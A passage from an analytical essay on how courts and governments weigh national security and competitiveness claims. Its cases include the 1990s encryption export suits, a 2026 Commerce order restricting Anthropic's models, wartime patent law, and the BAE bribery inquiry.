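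Bernstein sued in 1995. His case went to Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, who had vacated Fred Korematsu's conviction twelve years earlier. In April 1996, less than a month after Richey's decision, she refused to dismiss the suit and ruled that source code is speech. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she found the State Department's rules unconstitutional that December and the Commerce Department's in August 1997. She barred Commerce from enforcing its rules against Bernstein or anyone who wanted to use or publish his program, but suspended the order two weeks later while the government appealed.

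In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, voted 2–1 to uphold her ruling that the license requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they publish. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine, but Fletcher answered that this did not remove its protection, since computers would soon obey spoken commands too.

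She then found that the licensing system lacked the safeguards the Constitution requires. Officials had almost unlimited discretion and could leave an application pending indefinitely, and no court could review a refusal.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He saw encryption code mainly as a tool that most people want to use rather than discuss. He thought Bernstein might have a good claim about his own academic work but could not ask a court to strike down the rules for everyone.

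The majority did not decide whether the spread of encryption was dangerous. The government could have justified a prior restraint by proving that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a standard from the Pentagon Papers case. Its lawyers did not argue that encryption software met that standard. The judges therefore ruled against the licensing procedure without contradicting any intelligence official.

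Fletcher called the holding narrow. It did not cover all software, and it left open whether object code is speech. But the panel upheld Patel's declaration against the licensing of encryption software in general, because it found that it could not cut source code out of the regulations without rewriting them.

The ruling lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the court's active judges voted to rehear the case en banc and withdrew the panel's opinion, in an order also titled *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The most famous decision in favor of code as speech is therefore not binding on any court. The government changed the rules before the rehearing could take place, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 Patel ruled against him because he had no standing to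 challenge them.

### Junger: the precedent that survived

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 1997 the Commerce Department found that four of the five programs he submitted needed a license. It let him export a printed textbook chapter that contained encryption code, but said an electronic copy would need a license if it included controlled software. A trial judge ruled for the government, finding that source code is more a way to run a computer than a way to communicate.

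The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Judges then consider what the code can do when they decide how far the government may restrict it.

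Martin discussed the same intermediate test that Richey had applied in *Karn*, but he expected more from the government, which would have to show that the harms it feared were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction would directly reduce them. He accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but found that the evidence so far did not settle whether it did here. He sent the case back so that the trial judge could consider the government's new rules.

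*Karn* and *Junger* are close to a controlled comparison, because they involved similar restrictions and the same constitutional test. Richey refused to examine whether the restriction worked, while Martin said the government would have to prove it. But different judges decided the two cases, and Martin wrote after the government had dropped many of its controls, so requiring evidence carried little risk.

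*Junger* still binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. It establishes that source code is protected speech, but not that export controls on it are unconstitutional.

### Why the government relaxed the rules

People often credit the courts with ending the encryption controls. The order of events does not support this:

| Date | Government | Courts |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | Moves encryption to the Commerce Department | Patel rules against the State Department's controls |
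| August 1997 | | Patel rules against Commerce's controls |
| 1998 | Eases some exports, including to insurance companies | |
| May 1999 | | Panel rules for Bernstein |
| September 16, 1999 | Announces much looser rules | |
| September 30, 1999 | | Ninth Circuit withdraws the panel's opinion |
| January 14, 2000 | New rules take effect | |
| April 2000 | | *Junger* and *Bernstein* return to the trial courts |

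No final judgment struck down the controls, and they did not end. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could sell any encryption product to private buyers abroad, usually after a one-time government review. They could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments, but they still needed a license to sell them other encryption products. The bans on exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in place. In February 2001, some companies were still struggling to get approvals, according to eWeek's *Crypto Headache* (2001).

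The best-documented cause of the change is foreign competition. The CCIA, a trade group for computer companies, argued that encryption was already available around the world, so the controls did nothing for national security and sent jobs and sales to foreign firms. Commerce Secretary William Daley similarly described the change as an adjustment to "marketplace realities" that American companies faced abroad (USIS Washington File, *Clinton Administration Streamlines Encryption Rules*, 2000).

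The government also responded to the prospect of foreign competition. Companies worried that the European Union would let encryption products move freely among its members, and in the January rules the government promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage if that happened. In October 2000 the department eased controls on exports to the EU and eight other countries, though no court had asked it to.

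Lobbying turned the commercial complaint into political pressure on the administration. A House bill, the SAFE Act, would have relaxed the controls. In March 1999 the administration formally opposed it on national security and law enforcement grounds (Gregson, 1999, *Clinton Administration Opposes Encryption Bill*). Six months later the administration announced looser rules of its own. By then versions of the bill had 258 supporters, according to Route Fifty (1999), more than the 218 needed for a House majority.

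Congress might still have failed to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* notes that five committees had produced sometimes contradictory versions of the bill. The 258 supporters were 32 short of the two-thirds of the House needed to override a veto. But the administration had another reason to give way, because the technology industry's displeasure was starting to hurt Democrats before the 2000 election, according to a 1999 CIOL report.

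CIOL also listed the *Bernstein* ruling among the events that would have doomed the old rules anyway. The panel's opinion threatened the whole licensing system and was still in force when the White House announced the change. But the government had asked for a rehearing, and even a sympathetic account, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), called the decision's survival "a huge 'if'". The government had also begun to relax the controls in 1998, before any appeals court had ruled against them, and it went ahead with the change in January 2000 although the opinion was no longer in force.

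The lawsuits probably had more influence on what the new rules covered. Under the January rules, anyone could post free, public source code without a review, as long as they sent the department a copy or the web address. This was close to what Bernstein and Junger had asked for and went further than the September announcement. But the department attributed the change partly to the growth of open-source software, and the Congressional Research Service (2001) links the later concessions to criticism from companies, privacy groups and internet advocates.

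Competition and lobbying therefore seem to explain most of the change, including the freedom to sell commercial products, which no court had granted any company. The lawsuits may explain part of the timing and much of the special treatment of source code. Nobody can separate these causes cleanly, because lobbyists could cite the lawsuits and the same groups often supported both efforts.

The government also avoided losing in court by changing the rules. Moving encryption to the Commerce Department kept the appeals court from deciding *Karn*, and the January 2000 rules did the same in *Bernstein* and left *Junger* unresolved. The government may not have intended this, but it never had to defend its account of the danger before an appeals court that was ready to examine the evidence.

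The encryption dispute is mostly a counterexample to the erosion argument. The judge who deferred to the government kept a restriction on software developers in place, and the judges who ruled for developers relied on free speech. Groups representing manufacturers and software companies supported Bernstein in court, but none of the three courts based its decision on lost sales or foreign competition. Those concerns succeeded as an argument with Congress and the administration. The precedent is less reassuring for state AI laws, because the federal government cannot relax those on its own.

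### The order against Anthropic

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a "voluntary" framework for AI developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic then gave the government an early look at Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards for public use, before releasing it.

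On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it shut both models off for everyone.

The reported reason was that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that other companies' models had it too. On June 26 the department let some vetted users return to Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the order. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

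Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind. The government did not publish it, so its legal basis is uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department inform a company by private letter that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but had never used one to cut off all foreigners. The Cato Institute (2026) cited research that raised significant doubts about whether export control law was meant to cover AI models.

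An administration that opposed AI rules in the name of beating China used a security power to take the best models of an American company, Anthropic, off the market. This counts against the assumption that a government with more freedom will loosen the rules. The order might have reflected hostility toward Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. But the government also intervened in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI agreed to offer the model at first only to customers the government had vetted, but objected that this process should not become the "long-term default". RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals, an argument software companies also made in the 1990s.

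### A license in all but name

Critics with quite different politics concluded that the voluntary framework was really a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto preapproval regime after the OpenAI announcement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials finalized the framework in early August but declined to publish it. An October analysis in Lawfare also described it as de facto licensing. They reason that a developer who refuses to take part now knows that the government can shut off its model within hours.

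If these critics are right, the system has some of the faults the Ninth Circuit panel found in the encryption rules, since developers cannot read the standard they have to meet. It is also harder to challenge in court, because a company that agrees to delay a release has no order to contest, whereas Bernstein could contest the regulation that required him to get a license.

Anthropic had received an order but chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may get companies a faster and better result than a lawsuit. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The California company, which makes AI tools for lawyers, had lost access to Fable 5 and said this threatened its survival. It sued in Washington on June 23, asking a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government lifted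 the order a week later. As in the encryption cases, this weakened the lawsuit, because courts usually dismiss a request to stop something that has already stopped.

Legion argued that no existing export classification covers hosted models, which customers use over the internet, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Since the Export Control Reform Act limits court review, much would depend on how a judge understood this claim. A judge might see it as a dispute over whether one product belongs on a list, which Richey refused to review in *Karn*. But Richey acknowledged that courts are more willing to hear a claim that an agency has exceeded the power Congress gave it. Legion would have a better chance if it could show that the department has no power over hosted models.

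### Are model weights speech?

Because Congress has limited other kinds of review, developers may turn to the First Amendment, as Karn and Bernstein did. They would have to show that an AI model is speech, or at least that restricting it restricts speech. Most of the debate concerns model weights, the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, which they misread as holding that object code is not speech. The panel expressly left that question open, but its reasoning still supports their argument. It protected source code because programmers write it for other people to read, and nobody writes or reads weights that way. Nelson's dissent would apply even more strongly to weights,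 because nearly everyone who downloads them wants to run the model.

The digital rights group EFF, which fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same free speech concerns. *Junger* is the best precedent for this argument because the court held that code does not lose free speech protection by having a practical function. Researchers also share weights to study how models work, so a developer who publishes them could claim to be communicating with other experts. That claim is harder to make for weights than for source code. The court compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read, but even experts can interpret only fragments of what a model's weights do.

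The June order cut off people who used Anthropic's models over the internet. It did not stop anyone from publishing weights, and Anthropic keeps its weights on its own servers. A customer might therefore have a stronger claim than the developer. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects what people create with a language model, and EFF argues that freedom of expression requires access to such tools. But a judge could reply that the government restricted a dangerous product and affected speech only incidentally.

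Even if model weights are speech, the government could require a license. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval system with proper safeguards. The *Bernstein* panel looked for a short, fixed deadline and quick access to a court. A 30-day review might meet the deadline requirement, but secret standards and limits on judicial review would count against the system. If a judge instead applied intermediate scrutiny, the government could cite *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Supreme Court accepted a reasonable inference of danger. But that case involved a statute, and Congress has not passed one on access to AI models.

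The outcome might then depend on whether the judge examines the government's factual claims. EFF points out that other models with similar hacking abilities stayed on the market, so withdrawing Anthropic's did little to protect anyone. Karn made a similar argument, that foreigners could already get his code from a book. Richey refused to consider that argument, but a judge who followed *Junger* would have to ask whether the restriction reduced a real danger. Neither decision binds the Washington court where Legion sued.

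## Patents in wartime: payment instead of an injunction

A court can also bend the law when it chooses a remedy, after ruling for the patent owner. A patent lets an inventor stop anyone else from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. If a judge finds that a company infringed a patent but refuses an injunction, the patent stays valid and the company has to pay, but the owner can't stop it from using the invention. In effect, the company gets a license the owner never agreed to give.

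During World War I, American law replaced patent injunctions against military production with payment to the patent owner. Congress made most of this change, after the Supreme Court ruled against a Navy contractor in the middle of the war.

### The Krupp guns

Before 1910, an inventor whose design the army copied had little hope of payment. Nobody could sue the government without its consent, and Congress had consented only to claims based on a contract. If officials took the design without a contract, the inventor could sue only the officer responsible. An act of June 25, 1910, let a patent owner recover "reasonable compensation" in the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government, whenever the United States used an invention without a license.

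The act did not say whether the owner could still ask for an injunction. Krupp, the German arms maker, had sued General William Crozier, the army's chief of ordnance, in 1907 over three patents on guns and gun carriages. Krupp dropped every claim for money and asked only for an injunction to stop him from making more of the guns. The government replied that a judge who could grant such an injunction could close every arsenal in the country.

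In *Crozier v. Krupp* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court refused the injunction. Chief Justice Edward White reasoned that the government may take private property for public use if it pays, and that the 1910 act provided for payment. He also cited the "grave detriment to the very existence of government" that could follow if patent owners interfered with the making of weapons.

Congress had called the act "additional protection" for patent owners, so White's use of it to deny Krupp an injunction shows that he gave some weight to military need. But courts ordinarily refuse an injunction when money is an adequate remedy, and Krupp's lawyers had conceded that the act might provide reasonable compensation. The country was also at peace, and Krupp could still claim payment.

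### Turbines for the Navy

*Crozier* left open whether private companies that built weapons for the government had the same protection. The Cramp company contracted to build two destroyers for the Navy in 1908 and four more in 1911. It installed turbine engines that infringed another company's patents, and the patent owners claimed damages and a share of Cramp's profits. Cramp argued that, for the four later ships, the 1910 act had given the government a license that also covered its contractors. Its lawyers warned that patent owners could otherwise stop contractors from following the government's own specifications, which they called "an unthinkable result in these times".

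The Court ruled against Cramp on March 4, 1918, eleven months after the United States entered the war. White again wrote the opinion, *Cramp & Sons v. Curtis Turbine Co* (1918), which did not discuss the war. He held that Congress had passed the act to strengthen patents and had not licensed every invention to the government in advance. A Navy contract does not turn a shipbuilder into a public official, he wrote, so the shipbuilder must do its work without violating others' rights. The contract also supported the ruling, because Cramp had promised in it to cover any patent claims itself.

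On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the license theory in the Marconi company's suit to stop a contractor from making wireless sets for the Navy. Lower courts had relied on that theory to protect the contractor.

*Cramp* is good evidence against the idea that judges bend in wartime. The lawyers had made the security argument, and the Court could easily have accepted it, because White had used the word "license" in *Crozier* to describe what the government obtained. In *Cramp*, he explained that the word had a narrower meaning. But the ruling carried little immediate risk for the Navy, because Cramp's dispute was over money for ships it had already built.

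### Congress gives way

On April 20, 1918, soon after the ruling, Acting Secretary of the Navy Franklin Roosevelt wrote to the chairman of the Senate's naval committee. He said the department had understood *Crozier* to protect contractors and had bought patented equipment on that basis, leaving patent owners to settle or go to the Court of Claims. He said manufacturers now faced injunctions and punitive damages and were reluctant to take contracts, and he asked for an amendment to the naval spending bill.

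Congress passed the amendment on July 1, less than four months after *Cramp*. It covered any invention used or manufactured "by or for the United States". The added words "or for" protected the contractors. A patent owner could now sue only the government, and only for "reasonable and entire compensation".

A dispute over loading equipment showed how the Court would treat the new law. Melchior Lenke had patented a beam for lifting cargo out of ships that weighed about 1,300 pounds instead of 3,300. By January 1919, contractors had installed 810 beams of this design for the government without his permission. Lenke sold the patent and his claims against the government in 1920, and the buyer resold them to the Richmond Screw Anchor Company. An old statute voided most sales of such claims, so the Court of Claims dismissed the company's suit.

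The old statute would have taken away the company's claim against the government, and the 1918 amendment had already taken away its claim against the contractors, so the company would have had nobody to sue. In *Richmond Screw Anchor Co. v. United States* (1928), Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that this would raise a serious constitutional question. He presumed that Congress had meant to give patent owners "the exact equivalent" of what it took from them, and held that the old statute did not apply to claims the amendment had created. He accepted that Congress could end lawsuits against contractors to help the war effort, but insisted that the government pay the patent owners.

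During World War II, Congress also let the War and Navy Departments reduce royalties that contractors had already agreed to pay, through the Royalty Adjustment Act of 1942. Roscoe Coffman, who had invented a device for starting aircraft engines, sued in *Coffman v. Federal Laboratories* to stop two companies from complying with royalty-reduction orders. The Supreme Court ended a related case in 1945 without deciding whether the act was constitutional.

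### Section 1498 today

The 1918 amendment is now section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*. In 1951 Congress added a paragraph that protects contractors and subcontractors who act with the government's "authorization or consent". This removed any doubt about the 1918 wording, according to KEI's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US*. Since 1996, small companies, nonprofits and independent inventors who win have been able to recover their legal costs, unless the government's position was substantially justified. The section has covered copyright since 1960, so it comes up in arguments over AI training data.

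The section protects a contractor by making the government the defendant in its place. The law firm Wiley explains in *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors* that the patent owner can still recover, but only from the government and only in the Court of Federal Claims, the successor to the Court of Claims. The protection applies only when the invention is used by or for the government, so a company that sells to the public doesn't get it, even if the government considers its industry vital.

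The government can use this power in peacetime too. In a guide to the section, New York University's Engelberg Center argues that using the power could have eased the shortage of remdesivir, a COVID-19 treatment that doctors had to ration in the summer of 2020. The threat of losing control over a patent can be enough to make its owner cut prices. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, Health Secretary Tommy Thompson threatened to buy generic copies of the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer, the patent owner, cut its price to the government by almost half.

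National security can sometimes prevent a patent owner from getting even payment. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the government defeated a patent and copyright suit over identification software by invoking the state secrets privilege. The privilege lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger the country, and a judge may dismiss a case that the parties cannot argue without that evidence. Judges developed most of the rules for this privilege themselves, so it fits the erosion argument better than section 1498 does. But it protects government secrets, and a private developer cannot invoke it.

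### What an injunction is worth

A patent owner who loses the power to refuse use of an invention can also lose a lot of money. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in the cargo beam case, each beam saved 2,000 pounds of metal at 6½ cents a pound, or $130, for a total of $105,300 on 810 beams.

Suppose a single contractor had agreed to supply all 810 beams. The remaining figures are invented. Before starting work, the contractor could choose to make the heavier beams instead, so it would pay at most $130 a beam for permission to use Lenke's design.

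Now suppose the contractor has finished the beams but not delivered them when Lenke wins an injunction. Making heavy beams to replace them would cost $300 each, and missing the deadline would add a $50,000 penalty. The contractor can't defy the injunction, so it would pay Lenke up to $293,000 (810 × $300 + $50,000).

Without an injunction, a court would set a reasonable royalty, often by estimating what the two sides would have agreed to before the work began. If they would have agreed to give Lenke a quarter of the saving, he would receive $32.50 a beam.

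| Lenke's position | Per beam | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Can refuse permission before work starts | up to $130 | up to $105,300 |
| Wins an injunction once the beams are finished | up to about $362 | up to $293,000 |
| Can only claim compensation | $32.50 | $26,325 |

With the injunction, Lenke could demand about eleven times what a court would award him. Most of that demand comes from the contractor having committed itself before it had permission, not from the quality of his beam. Economists call this problem hold-up. In wartime, delay might keep a ship from sailing, so the patent owner could demand still more.

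The argument for letting patent owners keep the injunction is that courts may set royalties too low and take too long. Lenke first complained to an army officer on December 31, 1918. Nine years later, the Supreme Court was still sending the case back to determine how many beams the amendment covered and what royalty was fair.

In 2002 a jury awarded NTP, a company that held patents on wireless email, about $23 million from Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, an early smartphone. NTP then sought an injunction that would have shut down most BlackBerry service in the United States. The Justice Department asked the judge to make sure government employees could keep using their phones. In March 2006, before the judge had ruled, Research In Motion paid $612.5 million to settle. That sum also covered later sales and a permanent license, so it does not measure the value of the injunction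 alone.

### The aircraft patent pool

In 1917 the government tried to solve the hold-up problem in aircraft manufacturing by agreement. In 1914 an appeals court had upheld the Wright brothers' patent on controlling an airplane in flight, and the patent's new owner, Wright-Martin, wanted royalties from every manufacturer. Its main rival, Curtiss, also held important patents. The army and navy feared that lawsuits and high royalties would slow production, and in March 1917 Congress gave them $1 million to buy or seize the basic patents.

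A federal advisory committee on aeronautics instead persuaded the manufacturers to share the patents. In July 1917 they formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, whose members could all use the pooled patents for $200 per airplane. Wright-Martin received $135 of this, Curtiss received $40, and the association kept the rest. Payments to each company would stop once it had collected $2 million or its patents had expired.

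An agreement among competitors to share patents at a fixed price can violate antitrust law, but the Attorney General decided in October 1917 that this one did not. No court approved the pool, so it is not an example of a court bending the law, but it outlasted the emergency by decades. The Justice Department did not sue to end it until 1972, when it argued that the pool weakened members' incentive to compete in research. The association agreed to dissolve the pool in 1975.

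Historians disagree about whether the pool was necessary. The usual account is that patent disputes had paralyzed the industry until the government stepped in. Ron Katznelson and John Howells called this a myth in 2015. They found little evidence that patents had blocked production, and concluded that the government, as almost the only buyer of aircraft, had threatened to seize the patents in order to get them cheaply.

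The court records give their argument some support. By 1917 the federal appeals court for New York, where Curtiss had its main factories, had accepted the license theory in the Marconi case. Until the Supreme Court rejected that theory in March 1918, a New York manufacturer had a good defense against anyone trying to stop its military production. The army had also ordered few aircraft before the war, which would explain the industry's small size even if patents had no effect. Still, a manufacturer might have hesitated to build a factory while relying on a defense that the Supreme Court had not yet considered.

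### eBay and the public interest

Section 1498 never applied to ordinary commercial disputes, where judges usually granted an injunction once a patent owner proved infringement. That practice changed after MercExchange, a small company with patents on online sales, won a jury verdict against eBay. The trial judge refused an injunction, but the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals nationwide, reversed him under its general rule that courts should grant one except in unusual circumstances.

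In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. A patent owner must now meet the same four conditions as anyone else seeking a permanent injunction: irreparable harm, inadequate money damages, a balance of hardships in its favor, and no harm to the public interest.

The justices disagreed about how much would change. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for three of them, expected judges to keep granting injunctions in most cases, as they had for two centuries. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four, pointed to companies that make no products and use the threat of an injunction to extract high fees. He suggested that money may well be enough when the patent covers only a small part of a product.

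Both predictions came partly true. Christopher Seaman found in a 2016 study that after *eBay*, trial judges granted a permanent injunction in about 72% of the cases where they decided the question. But companies that existed mainly to enforce patents got one only 16% of the time.

The *eBay* ruling makes it harder to tell when courts are bending patent law under national security or competitiveness pressure, although nobody in the case argued that the country was losing a technological race. A judge who refuses an injunction against a strategic company today may be treating it as they would a furniture maker. The public interest factor also gives lawyers a legitimate way to raise competition with China.

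The same factor could favor the patent owner. Inglis (2026), in *Former Trump, Biden officials*, a commentary in Fortune, argues that American security depends on startups and that weak patent policy is undermining them. On that view, a judge harms national security by letting a large company pay for a startup's invention instead of ordering the company to stop using it. House Republicans have made a different security argument, against particular patent owners. Their bill, described by Esfandiari (2026) in *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act Would Limit Patent Rights of National Security-Designated Entities*, would prevent organizations on federal security watchlists from obtaining or enforcing American patents. That would go further than the treatment of Krupp, a foreign arms maker that kept its right to payment.

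### An import ban on iPhones

A patent owner can also ask the U.S. International Trade Commission to ban infringing imports. The commission is a federal agency, not a court, and does not apply the *eBay* test. It cannot award money, so an owner who fails to get a ban must sue for damages in court. Before ordering a ban, the commission must consider how it would affect public health and welfare, competition in the American economy, domestic production, and consumers. The President can cancel a ban on policy grounds within 60 days, as the Obama administration did in 2013 for Apple products that infringed a Samsung patent.

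The commission has rarely cited the public interest as a reason to refuse a ban. Before 2018 it had done so only three times, all between 1979 and 1984. The cases involved machine tools that carmakers needed to build fuel-efficient engines during an energy shortage, equipment for nuclear physics research, and hospital beds for burn patients. In all three, the commission found a specific need that American suppliers could not meet in time.

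The argument in Apple's case was more speculative. Qualcomm, which designs phone chips, asked the commission in 2017 to ban iPhones containing modem chips from its competitor Intel. In September 2018 Thomas Pender, an administrative law judge at the commission, found that the phones infringed one Qualcomm patent but recommended against a ban. He expected a ban to drive Intel out of the market for advanced modems and leave Qualcomm almost alone in it. He reasoned that this would harm competition and also national security, because the United States would have fewer companies developing 5G, then the next generation of mobile networks.

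Much of this reasoning followed the statute, which tells the commission to consider competition. The 5G argument went further, because it depended on predictions about what Intel would do and how that would affect the country. Pender came close to accepting competitiveness as a reason to withhold a remedy from an owner whose patent he had found valid and infringed.

The commission never decided whether the judge was right, because in March 2019 it found the relevant part of the patent invalid for obviousness. With no violation, it had no ban to consider. On the same day, another judge at the commission recommended a ban on some iPhones in a separate Qualcomm case. Apple and Qualcomm settled all their disputes three weeks later.

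Within hours of the settlement, Intel announced that it would leave the 5G phone modem business. Pender had wanted to prevent this exit, but it happened without any ban because Apple had gone back to buying from Qualcomm. The argument about 5G could also support either company, and the government used it on Qualcomm's side that same year in the antitrust case *FTC v. Qualcomm*.

### Secrecy orders

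Patent law also lets the government restrict inventors on security grounds. If the head of a defense agency or another interested agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must order the application kept secret and withhold the patent. The patent office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that an order lasts a year, but the office can renew it for as long as an agency says the national interest requires. Some orders only prevent disclosures that would break export rules, while others make the inventor treat the application as classified. An inventor may ask the office to lift an order, but the office forwards the request to a defense agency, which decides.

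At the end of September 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The patent office had issued 356 new ones in the preceding year, compared with 45 four years earlier. The Navy and the Air Force requested most of them. In a February 2026 video, *Your patent sucks*, a patent attorney put the total at 6,543 and said that only 18 orders in the 2025 fiscal year applied to private inventors without government ties.

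Inventors can seek compensation, but few of these disputes produce a court ruling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* records that Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force in 2014 over a secrecy order. A judge let part of their suit proceed, and the government settled the next year for $63,000.

In 2012 the patent office asked the public whether it should also hold back patents whose publication would damage the country's economic security. Under such a rule, the government could have barred an inventor from disclosing an invention on competitiveness grounds alone. Congress has not adopted the rule, and an agency that wants a secrecy order must still assert a danger to national security.

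## Competitiveness as an argument without a war

American judges have many precedents for deferring to the government about enemies and spies, but no settled doctrine for deferring to warnings that a ruling will reduce the country's exports or lose it a technological lead. The usual reasons for deferring to the government on facts are also weaker here. Officials may have secret intelligence about a spy ring, but they seldom know anything about a company's future sales that the other side's economists couldn't examine in court.

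Since the late 1930s, the Supreme Court has upheld almost any economic regulation that a legislature could have had a rational reason to pass. This deference to legislatures would usually help a state defend its AI law against companies that challenge it, unless the law also burdened speech or interstate commerce.

Courts are even less receptive to such arguments in antitrust cases. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a merger of two Philadelphia banks, which had argued that their city needed a bigger bank to compete with New York's. The justices held that a merger that substantially reduces competition is illegal even if it would benefit the wider economy. A lawyer with a competitiveness argument therefore has to fit it into some other legal test or present it as a security argument.

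### The BAE investigation

A British bribery case is a hard test of that second approach, because a treaty had ruled out economic arguments in advance. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997. Under Article 5, decisions to investigate or prosecute the bribery of foreign officials may not be "influenced by considerations of national economic interest" or by the potential effect on relations with another country. Without this rule, a government could help its exporters win contracts by ignoring their bribes, at the expense of exporters from countries that prosecuted bribery.

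In 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office began investigating whether the arms maker BAE Systems had paid bribes under its Al-Yamamah contracts to supply military aircraft to Saudi Arabia. BAE maintained that the Saudi government had approved any payments. In *Corner House Research v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2008), the High Court in London described how the company and the government tried to end the investigation.

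BAE first made a plain competitiveness argument. In November 2005 its lawyers told the Attorney General that the investigation would damage relations with Saudi Arabia and almost certainly lose Britain its largest export contract in a decade. Ministers backed the company the next month and added that Britain needed Saudi help against terrorism. The official in charge of the case replied that any major inquiry into defense contracts would have economic and political consequences, so investigators had to ignore those consequences. In January 2006 the Attorney General and Robert Wardle, the director of the Serious Fraud Office, let the investigation continue.

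Later that year, when investigators were about to gain access to Swiss bank accounts, a Saudi prince reportedly told the Prime Minister's chief of staff that Saudi Arabia would cancel its purchase of Typhoon fighter aircraft and end its intelligence and diplomatic cooperation unless the investigation stopped. The government did not dispute this account in court. Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote to the Attorney General in December. He acknowledged that Article 5 excluded economic interests and still mentioned his concern about the Typhoon negotiations, but based his request on national security. The British ambassador told Wardle that "British lives on British streets were at risk". Wardle ended the investigation on December 14 and announced that he had given no weight to commercial interests.

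Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged Wardle's decision, and in April 2008 the High Court ruled in their favor. The two judges accepted that a prosecutor may consider a risk to life, and they did not question the government's assessment of that risk. They objected that Wardle had given in to a threat against the justice system. They held that a prosecutor may do this only if the government shows that there was no alternative, and they had seen no evidence that anyone had tried to persuade the Saudis to withdraw the threat. They reasoned that a looser rule would encourage other governments to make threats and would let officials use a threat as a pretext. The judges accepted Wardle's account of his own motives but noted that stopping the case had spared the government commercial and diplomatic trouble.

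The High Court also explained how a country can turn an economic or diplomatic interest into a security interest. Britain relied on Saudi Arabia for intelligence about terrorism. Anything that harmed relations between the two countries could reduce that intelligence, and people could die as a result. A government can make this argument about any powerful ally, so Article 5 would have little effect if prosecutors accepted it every time. The judges thought the only way to keep security interests separate from economic and diplomatic ones was to require a prosecutor to show that ending the case was the only means of protecting an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, the standard in international law for excusing a breach of a treaty. But the judges did not rule on Article 5, because the OECD's working group was responsible for interpreting it and the judges had already found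 the decision unlawful on another ground.

### What the House of Lords decided

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed that ruling in July 2008. According to the New Law Journal's *Law Reports* (2008), Lord Bingham called the High Court's "no alternative" test novel and unsupported by authority. He asked only whether Wardle had stayed within the discretion Parliament gave him, and found that he had. He doubted that a responsible official could have decided otherwise. The Lords had new evidence that the Serious Fraud Office had considered trying to persuade the Saudis, and that the ambassador had thought this would not work.

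The Lords also declined to interpret Article 5. The legal blog Head of Legal explains their reasons, which Lord Brown set out most fully. The convention does not provide for rulings by courts, and a British judgment on its meaning could have constrained the government in the OECD working group. The Lords accepted only that Wardle's view that he had complied with the article was at least tenable.

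The Lords probably did not bend the law. British courts rarely overturn a prosecutor's decision in ordinary cases, and Parliament had never made Article 5 part of domestic law. But because both courts exercised restraint, neither decided whether the security argument was strong enough without the aircraft contract.

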